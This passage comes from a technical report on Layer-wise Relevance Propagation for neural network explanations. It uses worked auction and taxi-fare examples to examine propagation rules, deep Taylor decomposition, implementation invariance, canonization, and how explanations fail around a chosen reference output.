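The basic rule gives the same scores for all three networks. Under the positive-only rule, bidder 2 gets 450 in the first network, 900 in the second and nothing in the third, even though the bids and the price don't change. Each score makes some sense. In the second network, the price starts at bidder 2's 900 dollars and bidder 1 adds 200, as if bidder 2 had entered the auction first. The third network corresponds to bidder 1 entering first. The first network treats the bidders alike and averages the two orders, so its scores match the Shapley values. But someone who knows only how the price depends on the bids can't tell which of the three explanations LRP will produce under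 this rule.

According to Letzgus and colleagues, LRP assumes that the network's internal representation is "reasonably disentangled", because LRP relies on that representation instead of a reference point. They don't say how to measure "reasonably", so it helps to look at what the propagation rules assume.

### The reference point inside each neuron

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced deep Taylor decomposition, the best-known attempt to derive the rules from a general principle, in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near some point with a linear function. Applied to a whole network, it would start from a reference point x̃ where the output is zero and score each feature by multiplying the output's slope with respect to that feature at x̃ by x_i − x̃_i. For a photograph of a building,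 a good reference point would be the same photograph with the building blurred. Finding such a point requires a slow search that may not succeed.

Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time. They argue that training breaks a complicated function down into simpler ones, with neurons that respond to particular features in particular places, and that reference points are easier to find for these simple functions. Suppose the relevance of neuron k is its activation times a positive constant c_k:

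R_k = c_k · max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k)

While the neuron is active, the slope of R_k with respect to a_j is c_k w_jk. Neuron j's share is then

c_k w_jk (a_j − ã_j)

where ã is a set of lower-layer activations at which neuron k is just about to switch on, so that its relevance is zero. The shares add up to R_k, because the weighted sum including the bias is a_k at the actual activations and zero at ã.

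Every neuron has infinitely many points at which it switches on, and each propagation rule amounts to picking one to compare the actual input with. The neuron for bidder 1's lead has an activation of 200 and switches on where the two bids are equal. The rules differ in which pair of equal bids they compare the actual bids with.

| Rule | Implied reference bids | Bidder 1's share of the lead | Bidder 2's share |
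|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0 and 0 | 1,100 | −900 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 762 and 762 | 338 | −138 |
| Positive-only rule | 900 and 900 | 200 | 0 |
| Squared-weights rule | 1,000 and 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The last rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, which corresponds to choosing the nearest possible reference point. If the reference point is two bids of 1,000, bidder 1 offered 100 more and bidder 2 offered 100 less, so each accounts for half of the lead. If it is two bids of 900, bidder 1 accounts for all of the lead. As with the taxi fare, each split is correct for its reference point.

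Different neurons can use different reference points within the same explanation. The positive-only rule compares the actual bids with two bids of zero for the neuron that adds up the bids, but with two bids of 900 for the lead neuron. The final scores of 650 and 450 therefore don't compare the actual auction with any single alternative. They are easiest to interpret if each neuron captures one effect and its reference point makes sense for that effect.

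Going neuron by neuron has practical benefits. Montavon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on images of two handwritten digits side by side, to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. A Taylor expansion of the whole network around an approximate nearest reference point lost a large part of the relevance. The neuron-by-neuron version conserved it and put most of it on the correct digit. But c_k is exactly 1 in a network with one hidden layer whose output sums the hidden neurons, so this experiment couldn't test whether the assumption that c_k is constant holds in deeper networks.

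### Why a neuron that mixes effects causes trouble

In a deeper network, c_k summarises everything that happens above neuron k. Treating it as constant means that LRP divides the neuron's relevance among lower-layer neurons based only on what made neuron k active, regardless of which part of that activation mattered further up. A neuron that mixes several effects therefore passes them all down in the same proportion.

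This goes wrong in the earlier network that computes (x1 + x2) − x2. Both inputs are 10, so the first hidden neuron has an activation of 20 and the second has an activation of 10. The positive-only rule assigns the whole output of 10 to the first neuron as its relevance, which makes c equal to 0.5. If c were constant, raising x2 by 1 would raise the neuron's relevance by 0.5. But the relevance stays at 10, because the activation rises to 21 and c falls to 10/21. The neuron combines the effect of x1, which reaches the output, with an effect of x2 that the second neuron cancels. The rule for the lower layer uses only each input's share of the activation, which is half, so it gives each input a relevance of 5.

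The basic rule avoids the error because it also passes on the second neuron's negative relevance. If the denominators include the biases, the rule's scores in a ReLU network depend only on the function the network computes, as gradients do, so they are consistent even when the neurons aren't disentangled. Rules that favour positive contributions suppress some cancellations to reduce noise, so they rely on the network not needing those cancellations to undo a mixture.

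In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) ask whether the theory justifies such rules. They point out that c_k can't be constant everywhere, because a different input can produce a completely different output. At best, it is constant within a linear region, a set of neighbouring inputs for which the network's slopes are the same. A first-order expansion is exact only if the reference point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region in which a valid reference point may lie. Linear regions can be tiny in deep networks, since their number can grow exponentially with depth.

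Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the reference points of four common rules lie. Their network had three layers of ten neurons with random weights, and they compared the slopes at 1,000 random inputs with the slopes at the corresponding reference points. If the theory held, the slopes would always agree, but for each rule some did not. Some reference points produced the same output as the original input, so comparing with them couldn't explain that output. Sixt and Landgraf didn't train the network, arguing that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is true, but their test doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks or how much it distorts their explanations.

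A further proof shows that if the reference points stay fixed within a linear region, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to a form of gradient times input, which it was supposed to improve on. If they move with the activations, as they do under most rules, the result has an extra term that depends on how they move. The theory hardly restricts this movement, so a suitable choice of reference points can produce any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient." Deep Taylor decomposition has no counterpart to the fairness conditions that single out the Shapley value.

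Montavon and colleagues tried to guarantee at least one reference point by forbidding positive biases, so that an input of all zeros gives an output of zero. Sixt and Landgraf object that if every bias is −1, the output at that input is zero, but no neuron is active. All slopes are then also zero, so the expansion assigns no relevance to any feature.

This criticism undermines the claim, which Sixt and Landgraf found in several reviews of LRP, that the theory makes the method trustworthy. It doesn't show that every rule gives bad explanations. Deep Taylor decomposition is still useful for working out which comparison a rule makes, as in the table of reference bids, but it can't establish that the comparison is the right one.

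### Two neurons that cancel

The dependence on structure can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a network outputs its first input, f = x1, through a single hidden neuron, and both inputs are 1. Two more hidden neurons are then added that each compute 10·x2, with output weights of +1 and −1. They always cancel, so the function is still f = x1 and x2 has no effect on it, but the contributions to the output neuron are now 1, 10 and −10.

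| Rule at the output neuron | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1 | 0 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Positive-only rule | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Under the positive-only rule, x2 gets 10/11 of the relevance. If the hidden neurons computed 1,000·x2 instead, x2 would get 1,000/1,001. The gamma rule has the same problem even with gamma set to 0.25, a commonly used value. All four pairs of scores add up to 1, so checking conservation wouldn't reveal the problem either.

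Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, did the same thing to a real image classifier, VGG19. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave each one its own copy of the classifier's final layers, with no connection to the other three photographs. When LRP explains one copy's output, any relevance it assigns to the other three photographs is certain to be wrong. Researchers can rarely be this certain, because they usually don't know what a correct explanation would look like. LRP initially passed this test almost perfectly.

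Rao and colleagues then inserted an extra linear layer before the final layers. It copies the original signals and adds two neurons that each sum the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. Their contributions cancel in the next layer, so every prediction stays the same. The positive-only rule passes relevance through only the positive neuron, and nearly all the relevance moves to photographs that can't influence the output. Rao and colleagues show this shift in example images but don't quantify it.

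Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces cancelling pairs this extreme, so we can't infer from the experiment how wrong a typical explanation is. It does show that someone who controls the network's weights could steer the explanation without changing any predictions. That matters if an outside auditor relies on LRP to check which features a model uses.

Switching to a rule with more cancellation can make the map worse at locating objects. In a related test, Rao and colleagues showed the classifier a grid of four photographs of objects it recognised confidently and measured how much of the positive relevance for one class fell on the right photograph. At the pixel level, the gamma rule did poorly when γ was 0.01 or less, and well for larger values, including the positive-only limit. They suspect that the larger values do well because they preserve the signs that the last layers assign,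 so the pixel map mostly reflects where those layers found evidence. However, a cancelling pair can mislead the rule at these larger values.

### Should equivalent networks get the same explanation?

Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a basic requirement that an attribution method give the same scores to functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks that give the same output for every input. They call this implementation invariance. Their main argument is that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and nothing in this definition refers to the steps in between. They also argue that an explanation shouldn't depend on where training happened to start. A network often has more weights than it needs to represent a function, so different starting points may lead to different but equivalent sets of weights.

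Gradients meet the requirement because of the chain rule, which gives the same overall slope however one divides the computation into steps. LRP in effect replaces slopes with ratios over larger steps, and these don't generally combine in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks subtract 1 at different points, which could change the output only if x1 is below 1, but then both output zero. For x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both output 1. If the denominators leave out the biases, the basic rule gives the inputs relevance scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second.

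This particular disagreement comes from how the biases are treated. If the denominators include the biases, the inputs get 3 and −1 in both networks and the biases get −1, as expected from the equivalence with gradient times input. The auction and the cancelling pair are stronger counterexamples because they contain no biases. In networks that compute products, such as transformers, the scores for x1·x2·x3 can also depend on which two factors the network multiplies first.

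Defenders of LRP accept that two networks computing the same function can get different explanations, but reply that the method is meant to depend on the network's structure. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) contrasts LRP with a functional view, in which only inputs and outputs count, so equivalent networks must get equal explanations. LRP instead sends messages backwards through the network, and these depend on how the network is connected. The paper cites a 2019 comparison by Grégoire Montavon in which two implementations of the same function received very different relevance scores.

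The best argument for letting the explanation depend on the network's structure is that the structure holds information that the function doesn't. A network that has learned to recognise a cat by its ears and whiskers contains neurons for these parts, and an explanation that follows them can use what the network learned. In the auction, a score of 900 for bidder 2 correctly reflects that the second network uses this bid as its starting point. Letzgus and colleagues use this dependence in one of their repairs, which produces a more useful explanation by rewriting a network's last layers without changing its output.

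This defence works better for the auction than for the cancelling pair. In the auction, all three explanations divide the price between bidders who could each have determined it, and people can reasonably disagree about the division. In the cancelling pair, x2 never affects the output, yet it gets most of the credit. That breaks a weaker requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues list separately: a feature the function doesn't depend on should always score zero. One can reject implementation invariance and still insist on this requirement. The positive-only rule satisfies it only if the network contains no such pairs.

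The choice also depends on what the explanation is for. A developer studying how a network arrives at its answers may want to know that it computes something from x2 and then cancels it. A customer who asks which features raised a price is asking about the function the network computes, and for them the score's dependence on the network's internal structure is a defect.

### Rewriting the network into a standard form

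A compromise is to keep LRP but rewrite equivalent networks in the same way before applying it. Pahde and colleagues call this canonization and use it mainly for batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales activations to make training more stable. Once training is over, such a layer just multiplies each number by a constant and adds another. If it follows an ordinary linear layer with weights w and bias b, the two can be merged into one layer with

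w_new = s · w and b_new = s · (b − μ) + t

where μ is the average that the normalisation layer subtracts, s is its scaling factor and t is the constant it adds at the end. The merged layer computes exactly the same thing.

Merging a normalisation layer with the preceding linear layer can change the explanation. Suppose a linear neuron receives contributions of 6 and −2, which add up to 4, and the normalisation layer then subtracts 5 and multiplies by −2, giving 2. If the software passes relevance through the normalisation layer unchanged, it ignores the change of sign, and the positive-only rule gives all the relevance to the first input. After merging, the contributions are −12 and 4, with a bias of 10. The positive-only rule with the bias left out now gives all the relevance to the second input, which is the one that raises the result.

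DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, is harder to rewrite because it has a ReLU between the normalisation layer and the next linear layer. Pahde and colleagues first swap the normalisation and the ReLU, which requires a modified ReLU with a different threshold, and then merge the normalisation with the linear layer as before.

They measured the effect on four image classifiers, using photographs of 50 types of object from a standard collection. The table shows some of their results before and after merging. Faithfulness measures how much the classifier's score drops when the most relevant parts of the image are blurred first. The next column is the share of relevance inside a box around the object. Sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better. "Epsilon-plus" combines the epsilon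 rule in fully connected layers with the positive-only rule in convolutional ones.

| Network | Rule | Faithfulness | Relevance in the box | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | α = 2, β = 1 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| VGG-16 | Epsilon-plus | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | α = 2, β = 1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | Epsilon-plus | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
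| EfficientNet-B0 | α = 2, β = 1 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Epsilon-plus | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | α = 2, β = 1 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.28 |
| DenseNet-121 | Epsilon-plus | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

DenseNet benefits most from merging. In the other networks, merging usually moves relevance onto the object but has little effect on faithfulness, and the explanations become slightly more sensitive to small changes in the image. For EfficientNet with α = 2 and β = 1, merging makes all three measures worse, which Pahde and colleagues take as a sign that the rule doesn't suit that network. Merging seems worth trying, but it may not help.

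Pahde and colleagues also write that canonization can overcome the lack of implementation invariance, which is too optimistic as a general claim. Canonization removes only the kinds of redundancy that people have anticipated. Merging consecutive linear layers would undo the transformation by Rao and colleagues, because their two extra neurons have no ReLU after them and would disappear from the merged weights. It would not remove the pair that computes 10·x2, which sits behind a ReLU. A program could find and remove exact duplicates like these, but neurons that cancel only approximately, or only for some inputs, are part of what the network computes. The three auction networks don't contain any redundancy of this kind, and the function doesn't determine which of them should be the standard form.

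### Three meanings of "disentangled"

People can mean different things when they call a network disentangled, and a network may be disentangled in one sense but not in another.

Letzgus and colleagues focus mainly on separating coarse effects from fine ones. In their auction network, the neuron for the sum of the bids sets the general level of the price, and the neurons for the leads make finer adjustments. To explain the fine differences, one can therefore focus on the lead neurons. The network that starts from bidder 1's bid is not disentangled in this sense, because at bids of 1,100 and 900 the whole price passes through a single neuron.

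A network could also use separate neurons for separate ranges of its output. For example, one neuron could supply the first 1,000 dollars of the price and another any amount above that. None of the three auction networks does this. The neuron for the sum contributes in the same way to a price of 500 dollars as to a price of 5,000, so looking at which neurons are active isn't enough to divide its relevance into a part below 1,000 dollars and a part above it. Range experts, added outputs that each cover one interval, are an attempt to create this separation.

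Finally, neurons may correspond to concepts that people recognise, such as a cat's ear or the location of a house. Deep Taylor decomposition makes a similar assumption, that neurons respond to particular features in particular places. Individual neurons needn't match concepts for this to be useful, and the search for relevant subspaces looks for suitable combinations of neurons instead. But recognisable concepts don't guarantee a separation by level or range. A neuron for location would affect cheap and expensive houses alike, while a neuron for the part of a price above 1,000 dollars might combine location, floor area and the state of the roof. A network with recognisable concepts may therefore still be too entangled to show a user why a price is 1,100 dollars and not 1,000.

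## Why does the explanation fail around a chosen output value?

In the auction with bids of 1,100 and 900 dollars, suppose the seller values the item at 1,000 dollars and won't sell it for less. The seller wants to know which bidder accounts for the 100 dollars of profit. Letzgus and colleagues, who devised this example, say it can only be bidder 1, since bidder 2 wouldn't have paid 1,000 dollars. LRP gives a different answer, even if someone changes the network to output the profit instead of the price.

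The function to explain is now

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

where f(x) is the price and ỹ is the reference value of 1,000. Turning a network for f into a network for g takes a single change, which is to subtract ỹ from the bias of the output neuron.

### Subtracting the reference value at the output

Suppose the last layer computes f(x) = Σ_j a_j w_j + b. After the change, the basic rule gives hidden neuron j a relevance of

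R_j = [a_j w_j / (Σ_j′ a_j′ w_j′ + b − ỹ)] · (f(x) − ỹ) = a_j w_j

The denominator equals the output, so the two cancel and ỹ disappears from the result. Every hidden neuron therefore keeps the same relevance, and so does every input feature. Only the output bias's score changes, from b to b − ỹ. Letzgus and colleagues also conclude that the explanation stays the same except for an unexplained term, since biases usually count as unexplained factors.

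With a very large γ in the lower layer, the bidders therefore still get 650 and 450 dollars, and −1,000 dollars remain unexplained. The three amounts add up to 100 dollars, so a user who includes the bias when checking conservation sees nothing wrong.

If the denominator leaves out the bias, the hidden neurons' scores add up to the profit instead of the price. All scores then shrink by a factor of 11, to 59 and 41 dollars. The result a user sees can depend on how the software handles the bias. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compares two LRP programs on a single neuron that takes an input of 1, multiplies it by a weight of 1 and subtracts 0.25. Under the positive-only rule, the innsight package gives the input a score of 0.75, while version 2.0.2 of the innvestigate package gives it a score of 1. Subtracting 0.25 has the same effect as using a reference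 value of 0.25, so innsight rescales the explanation and innvestigate leaves it unchanged.

Another idea is to train a network without biases, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) mentions as a way to make conservation exact. This can't work for g, because doubling every input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output. Doubling both bids doubles the price from 1,100 to 2,200 but raises the profit from 100 to 1,200. Any ReLU network that computes the profit therefore needs a bias somewhere, and the explanation depends on where it is.

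### Why no function of the output helps

LRP produces the same pattern of scores for other functions of the price, such as one that ignores prices below 1,000 or one that converts the price into a probability, so using one of them doesn't improve the explanation.

The reason is that a propagation rule multiplies relevance by fractions that depend on the weights and activations but not on the relevance itself. Doubling the relevance of the output neuron thus doubles every score below it. For a given input x, each feature has a fixed multiplier c_i(x), and

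R_i = c_i(x) · (relevance of the output neuron)

Plain LRP starts with f(x), so c_i(x) is the plain score R_i divided by f(x). Now let the network pass f(x) through any further function h. This added part has only one input, so if it conserves relevance, it returns all of h(f(x)) to the original output neuron. The new scores are

R_i(new) = c_i(x) · h(f(x)) = [h(f(x)) / f(x)] · R_i

as long as f(x) isn't zero. With h(f) = f − ỹ, this is the rescaled explanation, 59 and 41. If a bias inside h absorbs some of the relevance, a different amount reaches the output neuron, but all the scores still change by the same factor.

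Letzgus and colleagues consider explaining the decision "is the price above 1,000?" instead, but object that many functions share this boundary. For a price P, the functions P, tanh(P − 1,000) + 1,000 and P²/1,000 all pass 1,000 when P does. At a price of 1,100, they exceed 1,000 by 100, 1 and 210. LRP would divide each of these amounts between the bidders in the same proportion, 59% to 41%.

Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) call the output a one-dimensional bottleneck in *XpertAI*. Any later step receives only a single number, so it can't determine which hidden neurons contributed the part above 1,000 dollars.

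The alpha-beta rule is a partial exception when β is above zero and ỹ is merged into the output bias. The −ỹ term then counts as a negative contribution and receives some of the relevance that would otherwise go to the negative neurons, which changes the balance between positive and negative neurons. But it reduces the relevance of all the negative neurons by the same factor, whether or not they matter near the reference value.

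Rescaling also can't correct the score of a feature whose value is zero, such as a black pixel, because that score is always zero. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that such a feature may be important relative to a different reference. In the earlier taxi example, a passenger who rides ten kilometres without luggage or vouchers pays 14 euros. Suppose this passenger usually takes the same ride with one suitcase, for 19 euros. The fare is 5 euros lower because the suitcase is missing, but the number of suitcases is zero, so its score is zero. If the denominator leaves out the bias, the whole −5 euros goes to distance, even though distance contributes equally to both fares.

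### The profit under different methods

The Shapley value can serve as a benchmark if the function to explain is the profit with a floor of zero, max(0, f(x) − 1,000). The floor makes sense because the seller keeps the item if nobody offers 1,000 dollars. Starting from no bids, bidder 1 adds 100 dollars of profit whether added first or second, and bidder 2 never adds anything, so their Shapley values are 100 and 0.

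The table compares this with several ways of using LRP, always with a very large γ. The arithmetic and the last network in the table are original to this report.

| Method | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the profit | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP with 1,000 subtracted at the output | 650 | 450 | −1,000 |
| LRP scores rescaled to the profit | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| LRP scores minus 500 each | 150 | −50 | 0 |
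| LRP on a network that subtracts 1,000 from each bid first | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling gives bidder 2 two fifths of the profit, although this bidder added nothing to it. Subtracting 500 from each score is no better, because it gives bidder 2 a score of -50 dollars, as if this bidder had lowered the profit. Subtraction would be correct if both bids were above the reference value of 1,000, because either bidder alone could then have reached it. When a bid is below that value, subtraction removes credit for dollars the bidder never supplied.

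Letzgus and colleagues used both adjustments as baselines when testing their own methods. They trained networks on five small data sets and computed Shapley values with the same kind of floor. They then divided each method's squared error by that of randomly assigned scores with the right total, so a result of 1 is no better than chance. The reference values lay a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the model's output for an all-zero input to its highest output.

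On an eight-bidder version of the auction, subtracting equal amounts had errors of 1.0, 4.9 and 23.0 at these three reference values, so it was never better than chance. Rescaling had errors of 0.33, 0.26 and 0.24. On a data set of Boston house prices, however, the error of rescaling rose from 0.36 at the lowest reference value to 0.83 at the highest. Plain LRP scores therefore contain some information about the difference from a reference value, but how much varies between problems.

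In the two-bidder auction, the rescaled scores also depend on how the network computes the price. Under the positive-only rule, the network that starts from bidder 2's bid and adds bidder 1's lead had plain scores of 200 for bidder 1 and 900 for bidder 2. Rescaled to the profit, these become 18 and 82, so most of the credit goes to bidder 2, who would not have paid 1,000. The network that starts from bidder 1's bid gives the correct scores, 100 and 0, but only because it routes the whole price through bidder 1.

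The basic rule avoids the problem with these bids, but not with others. Its plain scores are 1,100 and 0, which rescale to 100 and 0. If bidder 2 had offered 1,050, the Shapley values of the profit would be 75 and 25, since bidder 2 alone would have brought the seller a profit of 50 dollars. The basic rule would still give 100 and 0, and the rule with a very large γ would give 52 and 48.

For the basic rule and a network without biases, the rescaled scores equal the gradient times the difference between x and (ỹ/f(x))·x. This amounts to comparing the input with a copy of itself in which every feature is reduced in the same proportion. In the auction, the comparison is with bids of 1,000 and 818 dollars, which is reasonable. For a house worth 1,100 and a reference value of 1,000, every feature would shrink by an eleventh, including the year of construction, so a house built in 1990 would be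 compared with a smaller one built in 1809.

### How the general level hides the difference

Bidder 2 receives all of its 450 dollars from the neuron for the general level of the bids, which divides its relevance almost evenly because the bids are similar in size. This neuron has an activation of 2,000, compared with 200 for the neuron for bidder 1's lead. Rescaling the scores reduces their relevance to 91 and 9 dollars but leaves the ratio at ten to one.

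With a very large γ, the lead neuron's 100 dollars pass entirely to bidder 1, so this neuron alone would give the seller the right answer. One proposed repair is meant to set aside large activations for this reason. But the answer is right partly by luck, because the average bid happens to equal the reference value. If the reference value were 1,050, the difference to explain would be 50 dollars, but the lead neuron would still contribute 100.

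Training a network to predict prices reduces its error over the whole range of prices without singling out 1,000 dollars, so it gives no reason to expect a neat separation at that value if a user later asks about it. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Letzgus and colleagues found that relevance assigned to individual atoms hid the differences between chemical bonds, and *XpertAI* reports that plain LRP overstated the losses of a misaligned wind turbine.

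The small size of the difference also magnifies errors. An error of e in one score is a fraction e/f(x) of the price but e/(f(x) − ỹ) of the difference, so its relative size grows by a factor of

f(x) / (f(x) − ỹ)

This factor is 11 for a price of 1,100 and a reference value of 1,000, and 110 for a reference value of 1,090. With γ = 1, LRP gives bidder 1 a plain score of 719 instead of the Shapley value of 650. The 69-dollar gap is about 6% of the price but 69% of the profit. This partly explains why the errors of equal subtraction grew so steeply in the tests by Letzgus and colleagues, who measured them relative to random scores that shrink with the difference.

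Subtracting the scores for a similar auction only partly removes such errors. For bids of 1,000 and 900, LRP with γ = 1 gives scores of 591 and 409. Subtracting these from the actual auction's scores of 719 and 381 leaves 128 and −28. Bidder 2 made the same offer in both auctions but gets a negative score because the errors in the two explanations differ. With a very large γ, the subtraction would give 100 and 0.

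The model's prediction error also matters more when explaining a small difference between outputs than when explaining a whole output. The climate network of Mamalakis and colleagues estimates the global temperature with an average error of 0.068°C. This is less than half a percent of its 15.4°C estimate for 2022, but more than a fifth of the 0.3°C difference between 2022 and 2025. Even a perfect explanation of that difference would partly explain the model's error.

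### Subtracting the reference value earlier

The last row of the table above uses a network that subtracts the reference value from each bid before comparing them:

profit = max((x1 − 1,000)⁺, (x2 − 1,000)⁺)

Two new neurons compute how far each bid exceeds 1,000, which gives 100 and 0. The three neurons of the original auction network then take these two numbers in place of the bids. The sum and bidder 1's lead are both 100, so each contributes 50 dollars to the profit of 100. Both get their entire input from bidder 1's threshold neuron, which therefore receives all the relevance. If LRP leaves out the biases in the bottom layer, the final scores are 100 and 0.

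For bids that aren't negative, this network computes the same function as the original one with 1,000 subtracted from the price and negative results set to zero. LRP explains the two networks differently because they subtract the 1,000 in different places. In the original network, the −1,000 belongs to the output neuron, which depends on both bidders, so there is no obvious way to divide it between them. In this network, each −1,000 belongs to a neuron with only one bidder as its input. If the bottom layer includes the biases, bidder 1 gets 1,100 and the bias of bidder 1's threshold neuron gets −1,000, which should clearly reduce bidder 1's score.

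The advantage extends to other bids. With bids of 1,100 and 1,050, the threshold neurons have activations of 100 and 50, and LRP with a very large γ gives the Shapley values, 75 and 25. This network is disentangled in the sense that matters to the seller, because the part of each bid above 1,000 passes through its own neuron.

But the network works only for a reference value of 1,000, and a seller with a different minimum price would need another network. The construction is also possible only because each bid is a possible price. A model that values a house takes floor area, location and age as inputs, and one can't subtract the first 1,000 dollars from any of them. The hidden layers would have to provide the separation, and it is harder to tell there which part of an activation belongs below the reference value.

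### What other methods need instead

Subtracting a constant ỹ doesn't help the Shapley value or integrated gradients either. The Shapley value uses differences between outputs, so ỹ cancels, and integrated gradients use slopes, which ỹ doesn't affect. With zero bids as the reference point, the Shapley values of f − 1,000 are still 650 and 450. Both methods can solve the problem with a new reference point at which the price is 1,000. In the auction, this can be any pair of bids in which the higher one is 1,000, but the scores depend on which pair is chosen.

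| Reference bids | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 900 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| 900 and 1,000 | 150 and −50 | 133 and −33 |
| 0 and 1,000 | 150 and −50 | 183 and −83 |

If bidder 1 already offered 1,000 in the comparison, the profit comes from raising that offer. If bidder 2 offered 1,000, the actual bid of 900 is lower and counts against bidder 2. A seller who knows which comparison is relevant, such as last year's auction of the same item, benefits from being able to choose it. Other sellers have to pick one more or less arbitrarily.

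In other applications, a realistic reference point can be hard to find. For weather models, Higgs and colleagues suggest using an average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another run of the same model. They caution that an average state may never occur. Even when both endpoints are realistic, the straight line that integrated gradients follows between them may pass through states with no physical meaning.

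Letzgus and colleagues note that averaging over several reference points reduces the bias from choosing one but doesn't fully eliminate it, and that it requires much more computation. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several versions of this approach, including drawing the points from the data and, in particle physics, using background events instead of zeros. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output at the chosen points, so they explain the difference from ỹ only if that average is ỹ. In the auction, averaging the first and third rows of the table gives Shapley values of 125 and −25, which mixes two explanations that each make more sense separately.

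The alternative is to clip g by setting its negative values to zero, as with the seller's profit. At zero bids, f is 0 and g is −1,000, so the clipped function is 0 and the old reference point remains usable. Clipping requires the reference value ỹ to lie between 0 and f(x). If ỹ were 1,200, the clipped function would be zero at the actual bids, leaving nothing to explain. For negative outputs, Letzgus and colleagues instead set positive values of g to zero when ỹ lies between f(x) and 0.

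A suitable reference point has no such restriction. Mamalakis and colleagues also compared their 2022 map with the average map of 2070 to 2100, for which the network's output is 18°C. The scores add up to −2.6°C. Most of the globe has a negative score, and the Himalayas, eastern Asia and North America are among the regions that matter most.

Clipping can also distort the result. Suppose a property is worth 900 dollars for the building plus 200 for the garden, and the reference value is 1,000. Neither part reaches 1,000 alone, so the Shapley value of the clipped function gives each 50 dollars, even though the building is worth more than four times as much as the garden. Integrated gradients give the building 82 dollars and the garden 18. Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that clipping may introduce some bias, but they expect less bias than from choosing a new reference point. Their tests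 used clipped Shapley values as the standard, so their reported errors measure how far each explanation is from one of several reasonable answers.

According to *XpertAI*, subtracting the reference value and clipping is enough for gradient integration and for methods that remove features, but not for LRP. Gradient integration and feature removal evaluate the clipped function at other inputs, where the predicted price may be below 1,000 and clipping changes the output. LRP uses only the activations for the actual input, where the predicted price is already above 1,000, so clipping has no effect.

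### When plain LRP is good enough

The failure matters less when the reference value is far from the prediction. In the auction, rescaled LRP scores give bidder 2 about 41% of the difference for any reference value. The next table compares this with bidder 2's share under the clipped Shapley value.

| Reference value | Difference to explain | Bidder 2's share, Shapley value | Bidder 2's share, rescaled LRP |
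|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 41% | 41% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 40% | 41% |
| 500 | 600 | 33% | 41% |
| 800 | 300 | 17% | 41% |
| 900 | 200 | 0% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0% | 41% |

When the chosen output value is no more than a few hundred dollars, the general level of the bids accounts for most of the difference between that value and the prediction, so an explanation dominated by the general level is roughly right. As the chosen value approaches $900, bidder 2's correct share falls to zero, but LRP's explanation does not reflect this change at all.

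Plain LRP also works when zero is a natural reference value. For example, a hydrologist may want to know why a river carries any water at all, and a solar plant operator may want to know why the plant produces any power. Zero is also a natural reference when a forecast is expressed as a departure from normal conditions, because it then means an ordinary day.

The inputs also matter, because the basic rule compares them with zero. Higgs and colleagues show this with the Lorenz-63 system. In its original coordinates, the system never visits the all-zero state during its normal motion, so attributions relative to that state explain a departure from a state that doesn't occur. If the inputs are first rescaled to have an average of zero, the rule compares them with the average state, and a variable close to its average correctly gets a low score.

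Some uses of an explanation don't depend on the exact reference value. The air pollution study mentioned earlier used LRP to select inputs, and for that purpose it helps to include everything that sets the general pollution level. The same scores could mislead someone who wants to know why today's pollution is slightly worse than yesterday's.

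## Can the last layers be rewritten to fit the chosen value?

Letzgus and colleagues propose a repair called restructuring, which moves the reference value from the output neuron into the hidden neurons just below it. Restructuring uses algebra instead of training, so the rewritten network computes exactly f(x) − ỹ for every input. In the auction example, the rewritten network subtracts the 1,000 dollars in the neurons for the general level and for the leads, instead of from the final price. This can change the explanation because LRP depends on how a network computes its output.

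### Replacing the reference value with reference activations

Suppose the last layer computes f(x) = Σ_j a_j w_j + b. Restructuring looks for a set of reference activations ã_j, one per hidden neuron, for which

Σ_j ã_j w_j = ỹ

The function to explain can then be written as

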